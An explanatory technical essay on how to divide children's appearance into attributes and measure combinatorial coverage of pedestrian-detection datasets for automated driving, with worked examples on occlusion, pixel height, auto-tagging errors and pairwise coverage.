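Engineers name attributes after differences that people can see, but a detector may be sensitive to other differences. Yuille and Liu describe an experiment in which researchers moved a virtual camera around a computer-generated sofa. The average precision of Faster R-CNN, one of the detectors that Li and colleagues later tested on children, varied from 0.1 to 1.0 with the viewpoint. In another experiment, researchers pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey, and a network misidentified the monkey as a person.

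The appearances that stand out to people may not be the ones a detector misses. An engineer might well add a category for costumes after seeing a child dressed as a dinosaur, but the detector might find that child easily and miss one in a grey coat in front of a grey wall.

Networks can also pick up differences between image collections that look equally varied to people. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a network was trained to identify which of three large, diverse collections a picture came from. It was right for 84.7% of pictures not used in training, compared with about 33% for guessing. Two datasets that fill the same cells with children may therefore still be quite different for a detector. Some researchers instead look for rare cases in the network's own features, as examples with few close neighbours, but these features have no labels like "crouching".

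### The open world and the unknowns

Abrecht and colleagues treat "insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD" as one of fourteen safety concerns about neural networks in automated driving. They use "safety concern" to mean a source of weakness in the network. The weakness has no effect until a triggering condition occurs. For example, if the training data contains no crouching children, the network may be bad at recognising them. If a child then crouches in front of the car and the detector misses them, the result may be dangerous unless the lidar has detected the child or the car was going to stop anyway.

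The world varies practically without limit, while any dataset is finite. Some conditions are much more common than others, but rare ones can matter just as much for safety if they are severe. Data that a team records or generates may therefore get the proportions wrong and miss parts of the operational design domain (ODD) altogether. There will always be a gap between the dataset and the world, and safety engineers have to analyse and reduce it. Abrecht and colleagues stress the tails of the distribution, where rare events can still be too probable to neglect.

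Engineers can turn a written specification into coverage goals, which helps with the known part of the gap. For the unknown part, Abrecht and colleagues ask developers to argue that the unknowns add little enough to the remaining risk. Any automated driving system, with or without neural networks, will meet situations that its developers did not foresee. A table of filled cells can't provide the argument, because it has no cell for a kind of child that nobody has thought of.

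One proposal is to monitor vehicles in service and add new cases to the specification as they are found. This only works if someone notices the new cases. If a camera-based detector misses a child on the pavement and the car drives past safely, there may be no record of the miss unless another sensor detected the child. Statisticians can also estimate the probability that the next child will be of a type not yet seen, but someone must first decide what counts as a type.

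### The same frames at 100% and at 5%

The thousand frames of three children show how much the choice of types matters. By day, 630 frames show a fully visible child and 270 show a partly hidden one. At night, the counts are 70 and 30. The child is always upright, with one adult in view. The minimum is again 30 frames per cell.

| Attributes | Cells | Filled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, visibility | 4 | 4 | 100% |
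| Light, visibility, posture | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Light, visibility, posture, company (alone, one adult, other children, a crowd) | 80 | 4 | 5% |

Adding a whole attribute can never raise the score, because dividing a cell that has too few frames only produces smaller cells that also have too few. But splitting a single value can raise it. Suppose the children walk in half the frames of each cell and stand in the other half, and someone replaces "upright" in the second row with "walking" and "standing". Six of the 24 resulting cells are filled, so coverage rises from 20% to 25% with no new frames.

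The score also depends on the minimum and on the formula. With a minimum of 31 frames, coverage in the first row drops from 100% to 75%. De Gelder and colleagues use a formula that gives partial credit. A cell with N examples and a minimum of n scores N/n, capped at 1, and coverage is the average over all cells. With n = 31, the four cells in the first row score 1, 1, 1 and 30/31, so coverage is 99%.

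De Gelder and colleagues applied their coverage metrics to recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. About 75% of the recorded moments belonged to at least one of their ten scenario categories, such as "cut-in in front of ego vehicle". Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise this to 100%. But so would replacing all the categories with just two, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", from which an engineer would learn almost nothing about the traffic.

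### Does a public division solve the problem?

A relative measure can still be useful. Code coverage depends on whether testers count lines or branches, and either works as long as everyone knows which. Barzamini and Rahimi (2022), in *CADE*, argue that measures such as completeness mean little without a point of reference, because developers would not know when a dataset was complete. They propose a shared description of each concept that anyone can check a dataset against.

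If the division into cells is public, engineers can compare two datasets fairly, and outsiders can see whether a developer has merged inconvenient cells. A recording team can also use the empty cells to decide what to record next. Kroth and colleagues propose a similar process, in which a team compares its recordings with the target ODD and plans the next drive around what is missing. In aviation, Stefani and colleagues start from formally declared ODD parameters, so anyone who doubts the result can dispute a particular parameter. They check combinations of parameters last, because any data added to correct the proportions would invalidate an earlier check.

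Some evidence suggests that an outside description can lead to a better detector. After identifying wheelchairs through their network of terms, Barzamini and colleagues added 608 images of wheelchair users to a detector's training data. Its miss rate on 106 new images of wheelchair users fell from 12.8% to 5.7%. Part of the gain may come from the labels, because the new boxes enclosed the person and the wheelchair together, and the original detector had not learned to draw them that way.

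A public division of appearance into attributes and values can leave out the same cases for everyone who uses it. If nobody thinks to include children lying down, every dataset can score 100% without containing one. Justifying each attribute on the list doesn't reveal missing attributes or values. Barzamini and Rahimi report that about 75% of the topics their method generated were relevant, which measures how many topics were superfluous but not how many were missing.

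It is also unclear what score to require. De Gelder and colleagues leave suitable thresholds to future research and expect them to depend on the chosen categories and minimum counts. Alexander and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that people's confidence in such measures is difficult to justify. Even if a developer filled every cell of a public, carefully justified division, the detector could still miss children for reasons unrelated to the attributes used to define the cells.

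## Into which measurable attributes can a child's appearance be divided?

Engineers can divide a child's appearance into measurable attributes in five steps. They list candidate attributes, keep those they have reason to think affect detection, divide each into a few values, rule out combinations that can't occur, and check that people or software can apply the labels consistently. After the last step, they often have to return to an earlier one. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, for example, has no label for elderly people, because they are hard to tell from younger adults at the resolution of most driving images.

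### Where candidates come from

The six-layer model, which Kroth and colleagues use to describe datasets, is a good checklist for describing the scene in an ODD but is little help in describing a child. It sorts a vehicle's surroundings into the road network and its signs, roadside structures, temporary changes to either, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. Light and weather are environmental conditions. Children are in the layer of moving objects, as are buses and cyclists, and the model doesn't divide children any further.

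Ontologies, which are structured lists of the kinds of things in a domain with their properties and relationships, go into more detail. Herrmann and colleagues proposed ontologies for pedestrians and other road users in 2022. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues used a small selection of properties based on them: sex, skin colour, age, clothing colour, blur, occlusion, size in the image, and whether the person is a construction worker. They included construction workers because one of their datasets shows many of them beside railway tracks. Their selection doesn't include posture or mobility aids, and they note that the ontologies don't yet capture every feature relevant to safety.

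Researchers who work on surveillance images use longer lists of attributes. *Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2024) presents a dataset with 57 labels per person, including child, adult and elderly. *Open-Attribute Person Retrieval* (2025) has 65, and adds pushchairs, wheelchairs, canes, crutches, falling down and lying down because the usual datasets rarely label them. For pedestrian detection, *Integrating Language-Derived Appearance Elements with Visual Cues in Pedestrian Detection* (2023) starts from words that describe people, such as "crouching", sorted into types that include age, body, clothes, pose and direction.

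All these lists start from what people notice about other people, while a hazard checklist starts from what can go wrong. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team goes through each part of a plant and uses guide words such as "more", "less" and "other than" to ask what would happen if a quantity such as pressure differed from what was intended. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) describes CV-HAZOP, which applies this method to computer vision. CV-HAZOP divides the process of seeing into light sources, the medium between object and camera, the object, the observer (the camera) and the algorithm. It then combines the parameters of each with guide words, which gives a list of 1,470 entries.

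An engineer could apply the same guide words to a child. Applying "less" to height suggests a toddler, and "part of" suggests a child partly hidden behind a parked car. "As well as" suggests a child whose outline merges with a large school bag, and "other than" suggests a child in a dinosaur costume.

The checklist contains far more hazards than anyone is likely to test. Hu and colleagues kept the 954 entries that concern changes to a single image, looked for software filters that could imitate them, and tested eight, including frost, blur and reduced contrast. All eight filters alter the whole picture and cannot change a child's posture or clothing, so engineers who want to test those attributes need pictures of other children, real or computer-generated.

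### Which candidates to keep

The candidate attributes describe the person, the view or the scene. Each one listed below at least plausibly affects detection.

| Group | Attribute | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Height | A short person fills fewer pixels and disappears behind lower objects |
| | Proportions | A toddler's head is large relative to the body |
| | Posture | Crouching or lying changes the outline |
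| | Clothing | A snowsuit or rain cape can hide the waist and legs |
| | Carried objects | An umbrella can cover the upper body |
| | Mobility aids | A wheelchair user is lower and has a different outline |
| | Costume | The outline may no longer look human |
| View | Distance | A person further away fills fewer pixels |
| | Visible fraction | Body parts the detector relies on may be hidden |
| | Orientation | From the side, one arm and leg can hide the others |
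| Scene | Light | Dark images contain less detail and more noise |
| | Background contrast | The outline may blend into a wall or hedge |
| | Weather | Rain, snow and fog blur or hide people |

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* measured effects for leg position, orientation and hidden joints. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of camera systems for protecting vulnerable road users, lists wheelchairs as hard to detect because they have a low profile and can be confused with small vehicles or fixed obstacles. For costumes, there may be only a plausible argument. Keeping only attributes with a measured effect would be a mistake, because researchers can't measure the effect of something that is missing from their test data.

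An attribute that makes little difference on average can still matter in combination with another. Li and colleagues found that their eight detectors missed women only 1.2 percentage points more often than men, which was not statistically significant. The difference was 0.1 points by day but 3.4 points at night, when it was significant for six of the eight detectors. Dropping sex from the scheme because of the overall figure would have hidden the difference at night.

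### Why pixel height and age are separate attributes

Height, distance and the camera together determine how tall a person appears in an image. Light from the person's head and feet passes through the lens and lands on the sensor behind it, forming two triangles with the same angles. The height of the image divided by the focal length therefore equals the height of the person divided by their distance. With the focal length expressed in pixels, this gives

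pixel height = focal length in pixels × body height / distance.

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a child who is 1.0 m tall appears 50 pixels tall at a distance of 2,000 × 1.0 / 50 = 40 m. An adult who is 1.75 m tall appears 50 pixels tall at 70 m. A car travelling at 50 km/h would reach the child about two seconds sooner than the adult.

A scheme with only pixel height would put a child and a more distant adult in the same cell if both were 50 pixels tall. A scheme with only age would put a child at 10 m (200 pixels) in the same cell as a child at 60 m (33 pixels). With both attributes, researchers can compare children and adults of the same pixel height, whose images still differ in proportions. At 50 pixels tall, a small child's head takes up roughly a fifth of their height, or 10 pixels, while an adult's takes up about 7. Distance doesn't need to be a third attribute because it can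 be calculated from the other quantities once the camera is known.

A height threshold in pixels that suits adults can be wrong for children. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* calculates that a car at 30 km/h needs about 22 m for an automatic emergency stop, assuming 0.4 seconds of processing and a slippery road. A 1.7 m adult at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in its images, so the paper counts clearly visible people at least that tall as foreground, where a miss is most dangerous. A 1.0 m child at the same distance would be only 112 pixels tall and would count as background. The child would reach 190 pixels at about 13 m, which is too close for the car to stop in time.

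Pixel height also depends on what annotators include in the box. In *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset filmed from bicycles and e-scooters, the boxes include backpacks and child seats but leave out suitcases and buggies. A cyclist's box covers the bicycle and everyone on it, so a toddler in a child seat on a parent's bicycle has no separate pixel height.

### Cutting an attribute into values

To divide a continuous attribute into categories, someone has to choose the boundaries. Li and colleagues sorted images by contrast, measured as the spread of brightness across the pixels. They divided the values, which ran from 11.42 to 89.45, into three equally wide ranges, but 3,933 of the 5,933 images fell into the middle one. They also measured contrast over the whole image, which can be high even when a child in a grey coat is standing in front of a grey wall. To measure how well the child stands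 out, one could compare the pixels inside the child's outline with those just outside it.

Gannamaneni and colleagues divided pedestrians by size into ten groups with equal numbers of people. This works well for finding groups that a detector often misses, because every group is large enough to give a usable miss rate. But these groups can't measure coverage, because each contains a tenth of the people by construction. The dataset would fill all ten even if everyone in it were between 100 and 110 pixels tall.

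Boundaries for coverage should therefore come from outside the dataset. They could be based on braking distance or on human performance. Hu and colleagues showed altered pictures to about 2,000 people and measured how much the pictures could change before people became worse at recognising cars. On a scale from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1, people coped with artificial frost up to 0.84. Researchers could run a similar experiment with pictures of partly hidden children and set the boundary where people start to overlook them.

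Allowing more values for each attribute makes a scheme more precise but harder to apply. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* limits vehicle colour to eight values because preliminary studies showed that annotators would disagree with each other more if the list were longer.

### Making "partly hidden" measurable

Occlusion is a vague attribute that researchers have turned into a number. Most datasets grade it in two or three levels but set the boundaries differently. According to the definitions collected in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022), a child who is 38% hidden has low occlusion in EuroCity Persons, partial occlusion in Tsinghua-Daimler and heavy occlusion in CityPersons and Caltech. KITTI uses descriptions such as "difficult to see" instead of percentages. The percentages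 are partly guesswork, since annotators have to estimate where the hidden feet would be.

Gilroy and colleagues calculate, rather than guess, how much of a person is hidden. Software looks for points on the body, such as shoulders and knees, scores how visible each one is, and marks those with low scores as hidden. A second network outlines the person's pixels to check which points really are hidden. The software then groups the visible points into body parts, each with a fixed share of the body's surface, and adds up the shares to work out how much of the person is hidden, from 0 to 99%. A person checked the difficult cases where almost everything was hidden.

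They used this method to build a test set of 820 people, with at least 55 in each ten-percentage-point band of how much of the body was hidden, and ran seven detectors on it. In some images, they had pasted in the obstacles. The detectors generally began to find markedly fewer people once more than half the body was hidden, but RetinaNet's decline began at about 30%. A test set divided only at 35% could not have shown this difference.

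The shares come from the "rule of nines", which doctors use to estimate the extent of burns. The method probably needs adjusting for small children. In the original rule, an adult's head has 9% of the body's surface and each leg 18%, while the usual figures for a one-year-old are about 18% for the head and 14% for each leg. If a low wall hides both legs, the child counts as 36% hidden using the adult shares but 28% using the infant shares, which puts the two results on opposite sides of the common 35% boundary.

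A single percentage also doesn't show which body parts are hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* found that a hidden hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate far more than a hidden eye, ear or nose, so two children with the same percentage visible may not be equally hard to detect.

### A scheme with six attributes

The following scheme for children is small enough to work through by hand and detailed enough to show the difficulties.

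| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Apparent age (4) | toddler (up to 3), young child (4 to 7), older child (8 to 12), teenager (13 to 17) |
| Posture (5) | upright, crouching, sitting, lying, in a wheelchair |
| Clothing and outline (5) | close-fitting clothes, bulky clothes, costume, large carried object, walking aid |
| Visible fraction (4) | at least 90%, 65% to under 90%, 25% to under 65%, under 25% |
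| Light (3) | day, twilight, night |
| Pixel height (3) | 25 to 49, 50 to 89, 90 or more |

Each child must get exactly one value per attribute, so overlapping cases need rules. "Upright" includes standing, walking and running. A child sitting in a wheelchair counts only as "in a wheelchair". If a child in a costume is carrying a large bag, the annotator records whichever changes the child's outline more.

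The boundaries for visible fraction match those used for CityPersons, so a team could reuse its annotations. The boundaries for pixel height follow from the formula. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an upright child 1.0 m tall is 25 pixels high at 80 m, 50 at 40 m and 90 at about 22 m, which is the emergency stopping distance at 30 km/h. Natural light doesn't have to be labelled by hand, because software can calculate the sun's position from the time and place of the recording. Twilight can be defined as the period when the sun is less than 6 degrees below the horizon. The sun's position doesn't show whether a child at night is standing under a street lamp.

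The scheme leaves out orientation, background contrast, weather and clothing colour, although there are good reasons to include each of them. It already has 4 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 3,600 combinations, and adding orientation with three values (front, side and back) would make 10,800. A team whose detector has trouble with people seen from the side might reasonably add orientation and drop another attribute.

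Some of the 3,600 combinations can't occur. If crutches on the lap of a child in a wheelchair count as a carried object, no child can be "in a wheelchair" and also have a "walking aid". Ruling out this pair removes 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations and leaves 3,456.

Other combinations are merely unlikely, such as a toddler lying in the road at night. Removing an empty cell raises the coverage score without adding any images, so a team should need a better reason than rarity to remove one. If the ODD limits the vehicle to daytime driving, for example, the team can drop the cells for twilight and night. Geometry can also make a cell unlikely. A child lying side-on to the camera may be only 25 cm tall, and would reach 90 pixels only at less than 6 m. A car at 30 km/h couldn't stop in that distance, but a car pulling out of a parking space could, so the cell should stay for such a car.

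### Can people label it?

Age is the hardest of the six to label. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* reports a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.42 for age. The two annotators who worked for Li and colleagues agreed much more closely, with a Cohen's kappa (the equivalent for two people) of between 0.83 and 0.93. However, they labelled only people who were hardly hidden, and they had no "unknown" option to disagree about, so their higher agreement doesn't mean that they were more careful.

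In the counts behind the lower figure, the five annotators agreed on the age group of 5,319 people and disagreed about 519. In 469 of these disagreements, at least one annotator chose "unknown". In the other 50, some annotators chose "child" and the others chose "adult". If about 1.2% of the 5,838 people were children, as was the case across the six datasets, there were only about 70 children, not many more than the 50 people who were labelled both "child" and "adult".

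To prepare, the annotators labelled a set of images together, then compared and discussed their answers. The conclusions went into written guidelines, which specify that for children "the smaller size is a must". A tall eleven-year-old is therefore likely to be labelled an adult or unknown. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also ties age to height in the data, so a researcher who later wanted to separate the two would find hardly any tall children.

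Four age groups will be harder to label than two. Annotators could mark a child whose age group is unclear as "child, age unclear". That child would count towards the total number of children but not towards any of the four age groups. If many children are marked this way, the team should merge some of the groups.

Annotators often cannot tell a five-year-old from a nine-year-old when the child is only 25 to 49 pixels tall. Video can help if the car later drives closer to the child, because a team could label the age in the clearest frame and copy it to the distant ones. In nuImages, the annotation tool copies a person's labels from one key frame to the other frames in the sequence. Visible fraction and posture can change from frame to frame, so someone has to label them separately in each one.

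Labels such as "child" and "wheelchair" also attach sensitive information to pictures of people who mostly don't know that a car has filmed them. The vocabulary of *Open-Attribute Person Retrieval* was designed for searching surveillance images. A team that uses similar labels to find wheelchair users in its recordings also makes it easier to find a particular wheelchair user. Publishing only the number of examples in each cell would reduce this risk, but outsiders couldn't check the labels.

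### Automatic tagging

Labelling millions of people by hand would take a long time, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Gannamaneni and colleagues cropped pedestrians out of driving images and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find the description, or tag, that best fitted each one. They removed the smallest pedestrians, whom people could not label reliably either. They checked 60 crops by hand for each tag in each dataset. Precision is the share of the tags that were right, and recall is the share of the people with that property who got the tag.

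| Tag | Dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | BDD100K | 69% | 93% |
| Young | Cityscapes | 56% | 97% |
| Young | RailSem19 | 42% | 94% |
| Adult | BDD100K | 95% | 76% |
| Adult | Cityscapes | 99% | 70% |
| Adult | RailSem19 | 97% | 55% |

CLIP found nearly all the young people but also tagged many adults as young. With 60 crops per tag, the precision figures could easily be off by 10 points. They also aren't error rates for children, because the tag "young" must have included many young adults. The precision and recall imply that about 36% of the people in BDD100K and 28% in Cityscapes were really "young", while human annotators put the share of children at about 1% in BDD100K and 2% in CityPersons, which uses the Cityscapes images. A team that used the tag to count children would greatly overcount them.

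CLIP recognised bright clothes on only 23% of the people wearing them in Cityscapes and 30% in BDD100K. Fewer than half of the BDD100K crops it tagged as not blurry were sharp.

If the error rates are known, a team can partly correct for them. The miss rate for people tagged "young" is a mixture of the rates for people who really are young and for mislabelled adults. Gannamaneni and colleagues separate the two with a formula that, for a detector's miss rate, comes to

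true rate for young = (Y × a − A × (1 − y)) / (y + a − 1),

where Y and A are the miss rates for people tagged "young" and "adult", and y and a are the precisions of the two tags. Suppose a detector misses 30% of those tagged "young" in Cityscapes and 15% of those tagged "adult". With y = 0.56 and a = 0.99, the corrected rate is (0.297 − 0.066) / 0.55 = 42%. The same method puts the rate for adults at just under 15%, so the true gap is about 27 points, while the uncorrected tags show only 15.

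The formula assumes that the tagger's errors are independent of the detector's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true, perhaps because both may fail on the same image, such as one of a child in deep shadow. They tested the correction on photographs of celebrities with known labels, using a network that often failed to recognise people in hats as people. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%. The estimate from the noisy tags was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For people in hats without beards, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% compared with a true rate of 51%.

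The correction becomes unstable when the two precisions add up to little more than 1. For blur in BDD100K they were 71% and 48%, so the formula divides by 0.19 and magnifies any error about fivefold. This may explain why all five of the weakest groups the method found for a detector on BDD100K consisted of people tagged as not blurry, although one would expect blurry people to be harder to detect.

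Networks trained to recognise personal attributes do fairly well on surveillance images. Researchers usually report mean accuracy, which is the average of the network's accuracy on people who have an attribute and its accuracy on people who don't. Always answering "no" therefore scores 50%. *Uncertainty-Aware Pedestrian Attribute Recognition via Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) reports 88.5% and 90.7% on two standard datasets, but only about 81% on two others where nobody in the test images appears in the training images. *UniPAR* (2026) reports 79.6% on the dataset with 57 attributes. A recording team will normally film people who are not in the training images, so 80% is probably the more realistic figure.

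Performance also varies widely between the attributes in these averages. *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) reports 94% precision for hats (296 images) but only 67% for sweaters (2,802 images) in its training results on one surveillance dataset. Sweaters are evidently harder to define than hats. The network never correctly recognised "other" upper clothing, a leftover category with 35 images. Clothes that give a child a rare outline, such as costumes, could easily end up in a category like that.

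Vision-language models can answer written questions about a whole scene. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) used several, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to list the ODD conditions visible in camera images. Recall was 73%, which the researchers consider too low for a car to rely on while driving. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. A missed condition is also less serious in a dataset than on the road, because it makes coverage look worse than it is, though a false tag can make an empty cell look full.

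False tags distort counts of rare attributes the most. Suppose a tagger is right about 90% of children and 90% of adults, and 120 of 10,000 people are children. It will tag 108 children and 988 adults as children, so only about one in ten of the people it tags will be a child. Those tags can't support a coverage score, but they can reduce annotation work. An annotator who checks only the 1,096 tagged people, about a ninth of the total, would find 108 of the 120 children.

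## How is coverage counted over combinations of attributes?

Six attributes (apparent age, posture, clothing and outline, visible fraction, light, and pixel height) divide children into 3,600 cells, more than most recording teams can expect to fill. An easier target is for the dataset to contain every pair of values from two different attributes. A crouching child at night fills one such pair, whatever the child's age or clothes. Software testers have long used this approach to choose test cases when they can't try every combination of inputs.

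### Pairs, triples and whole cells

The usual measure is t-way coverage, the share of all possible combinations of t attribute values that appear in a dataset. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, write it as

t-way coverage = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where |Dᵗ| is the number of different t-way combinations in the dataset and |Uᵗ| is the number of valid ones.

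Age and posture have 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of values. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six attributes, and adding the products for all 15 gives 238 pairs of values. The same method gives 1,248 triples. Each annotated child has one value for every attribute, so the child fills one cell, 15 pairs and 20 triples.

| Attributes combined | Possible combinations | Filled by one child | Children needed, at least |
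|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 238 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 1,248 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 3,649 | 15 | 400 |
| 5 | 5,640 | 6 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 3,600 | 1 | 3,600 |

A team needs at least 25 children to cover all the pairs, because each child shows only one of the 25 combinations of posture and clothing. This is more than the 16 obtained by rounding up 238 / 15. Twenty-five children are enough if the team chooses them using a standard mathematical design called an orthogonal array.

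Li and colleagues labelled 591 children, who could fill at most 16% of the 3,600 cells. A sample of that size could cover every pair of attribute values, but this one can't because it excludes anyone under 50 pixels tall. The 21 pairs that include the lowest height band are therefore empty, which limits pair coverage to 91%.

The thousand frames of three children also cover a larger share of pairs than of cells. Divided by posture, light and visibility, with at least 30 frames required for each value, pair or cell to count as covered, they cover five of the nine single values (56%), eight of the 24 pairs (33%) and four of the 20 cells (20%).

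A dataset can cover every pair of attribute values and still miss many combinations of three or more. For example, it might have a crouching child at night, a crouching child in bulky clothes and an upright child in bulky clothes at night. Together they cover every pair among crouching, bulky clothes and night, but no child has all three. If 25 children fill all 238 pairs, they can still fill at most 500 of the 1,248 triples and 0.7% of the cells.

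### Do failures depend on only a few attributes?

Counting pairs makes most sense if failures usually depend on one or two attributes, as they often do in conventional software. Cody and Freeman cite evidence that most software faults come from interactions between two, three or four components. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, cite case studies from spacecraft and medical software in which one or two input values were enough to trigger many errors.

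A program usually fails because it runs a faulty instruction, and whether it runs that instruction often depends on only a few conditions. Suppose a ticket machine crashes whenever someone buys a child's ticket with a foreign card. Any test with that pair of inputs will reveal the fault, whatever the destination or time of day.

Several attributes may each lower a detector's confidence a little and together make it miss a child, even though it has no single instruction for, say, crouching children at night. Suppose a detector gives a clearly visible child a confidence of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.25. Crouching, darkness and being half hidden each take off 0.2, and bulky clothes take off 0.1. Any three of these leave the confidence at 0.3 or higher, but all four lower it to 0.2, so the detector misses the child. A test set with every combination of three attributes would include a child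 with all four only by luck.

Even when a pair of attributes causes failures, one example may not reveal them. The ticket machine crashes every time the pair occurs, but a detector might find one crouching child at night and miss the next.

Some known failures involve few attributes. A hidden knee is enough to raise the miss rate, and Li and colleagues found a significant difference between women and men only at night, so that failure depends on two attributes, gender and time of day. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, point out that accidents involve several conditions at once, as when a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. Failures that need four or five attributes are hard to notice in ordinary test data, so a list of known failures will tend to over-represent those that need only one or two.

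Models that answer questions about photographs provide a more direct test. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) took 1,500 questions and degraded the photographs in five ways, such as blur, and the text in five ways, such as typing errors. They applied each at four strengths, so every question had 40 versions with one change and 400 with a change to both the photograph and the text. Two Qwen models failed at least one of the 400 combinations for 26% and 29% of the questions that they had each answered correctly in the original and in all 40 single-change versions, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual combinations.

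Wan and Wang also tried to find the affected questions using only 25 combinations per question. They treated the type and strength of each change as four attributes and chose 25 combinations that contained every pair of values. Again, 25 is the minimum because two attributes have five values each. On average, these tests found 53% of the affected questions for one Qwen model and 57% for the other. Starting with the strongest changes instead found 65% and 68%.

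The guarantee depends on how the testers define the attributes. If they had treated the photograph and the text as two attributes, with the 20 degraded versions of each as its values, covering every pair would have meant running all 400 combinations, and they would have found every affected question.

The experiment is a good reason not to assume that covering pairs is enough for learned models, although it didn't test pedestrian detectors and typing errors have no equivalent on a street. With a realistic simulator, a team could test the assumption for children by creating images for all 3,600 cells and checking how many of the detector's misses a smaller set would have found. Until someone does this, full pair coverage is better treated as a minimum requirement.

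### A jaywalking child in 21 tests

Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch apply pair coverage to a scene in which a child walks across the road in front of a car at a junction with traffic lights. They based the scene on tests by Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme. Ten attributes describe it, including the time of day, fog, the state of the road, whether the person is an adult or a child, and how well the person stands out from the background. These attributes allow 11,520 combinations. Requiring wet or icy roads to show reflections reduces this to 9,216.

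The open-source program PICT found a set of 21 tests that covers all 321 possible pairs, and a set of 73 that covers all triples. The team already had eight simulated scenarios, which covered 175 pairs (54.5%). Starting from those eight, PICT added 15 more to cover the remaining pairs. The total is 23 rather than 21 because nobody had chosen the first eight to cover pairs.

Gladisch and colleagues also compared these tests with random ones. On average, 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs and 50 missed about three, while 100 typically covered every pair. The same number of sightings in real traffic would miss many more, because a recording car meets children mostly by day, while a random generator can produce night as often as day. If one child in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, one sighting in ten is at night, and the two are independent, a team would expect to see about 10,000 children for each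 wheelchair user seen at night.

Each of the 21 tests is only a description of an image that someone still has to film or generate. The tests leave out much of the variety among children. Age has only two values, and the person can only be a pedestrian, jogger or cyclist. A dataset could cover all 321 pairs without including a crouching child or a wheelchair user.

The same problem affects their scores for existing datasets. They recorded whether each of 34 labels, such as "person" or "tunnel", was present in each Cityscapes image. Any two labels have four possible combinations of present and absent, which gives 2,244 combinations in total. The training images covered 89.8% of these and the validation images 82.9%. A2D2, a larger driving dataset, covered 96.4% of 2,812 combinations. None of these labels distinguishes a child from an adult, so the scores would be the same if every person in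 the images were an adult. Some of the missing combinations may not matter. For example, the label for the recording car has the same value in every Cityscapes training image, so every combination with its other value is missing.

### Minimum counts, impossible combinations and weights

Under the basic definition, a single example fills a pair, so one wrong label can fill it too. Raising the minimum quickly increases the number of children needed. If every pair needs 30 different children, the 25 combinations of posture and clothing alone require at least 25 × 30 = 750. With 591 children, a team could fill at most 19 of those combinations. Putting 30 children in every cell would take 108,000.

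Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, let the minimum vary. In their measure, k-projection coverage, k plays the same role as t. Experts give each value a whole-number weight, and the number of examples a combination needs is normally the product of its weights. The score is

coverage = sum of min(examples, number needed) / sum of numbers needed,

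taken over all combinations of k values. Extra examples of one combination can't make up for a shortage in another.

Suppose lying has a weight of 3, night has a weight of 2, and upright and day have a weight of 1 each. The dataset then needs six lying children at night, three lying by day, two upright at night and one upright by day, twelve in total. If it has 900 upright children by day, 100 upright at night and none lying down, it scores (1 + 2) / 12 = 25%. Without weights, it would score 50%.

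Multiplying the weights works best if the attributes are largely independent, as Cheng and colleagues assume. If lying down is particularly dangerous at night because drivers behind can't see the child either, the product of the two weights may be too low. Experts would then have to set the weight for that combination directly.

Cells could also be weighted by risk, but a dataset can then score highly while missing a rare group entirely. Because children standing on the pavement are much more common, they could account for 100 times as much risk as children lying in the road. A dataset with no children lying in the road would then score 99% on those two cells. This weighting is only right if the detector misses both groups at the same rate, and it may well miss children lying in the road far more often if the dataset has none. Exposure is also mostly guesswork for rare postures. A team could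 use risk to decide which gaps to fill first and still report the unweighted score.

Impossible combinations need to be excluded from the total, or no dataset could reach 100%. Removing the one impossible pair in the six-attribute scheme, a wheelchair with a walking aid, leaves 237 pairs and 1,234 triples. A set of 24 well-chosen children can cover every remaining pair.

Cheng and colleagues have experts write such rules down, and a program checks, for each pair, whether at least one complete description containing it obeys them. Their demonstration uses six road conditions, including weather and the number of lanes. One pair is impossible, because a car can't drive in the second lane of a one-lane road. Starting from five images, their program used a simulator to generate six more, and the eleven images covered all 69 remaining pairs.

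Checking the rules is computationally very hard in the worst case, but a computer can go through all 3,600 descriptions of a child. Mistakes in the rules are a bigger worry, because if an engineer wrongly excludes a combination, such as toddlers at night, it will not appear in the list of gaps.

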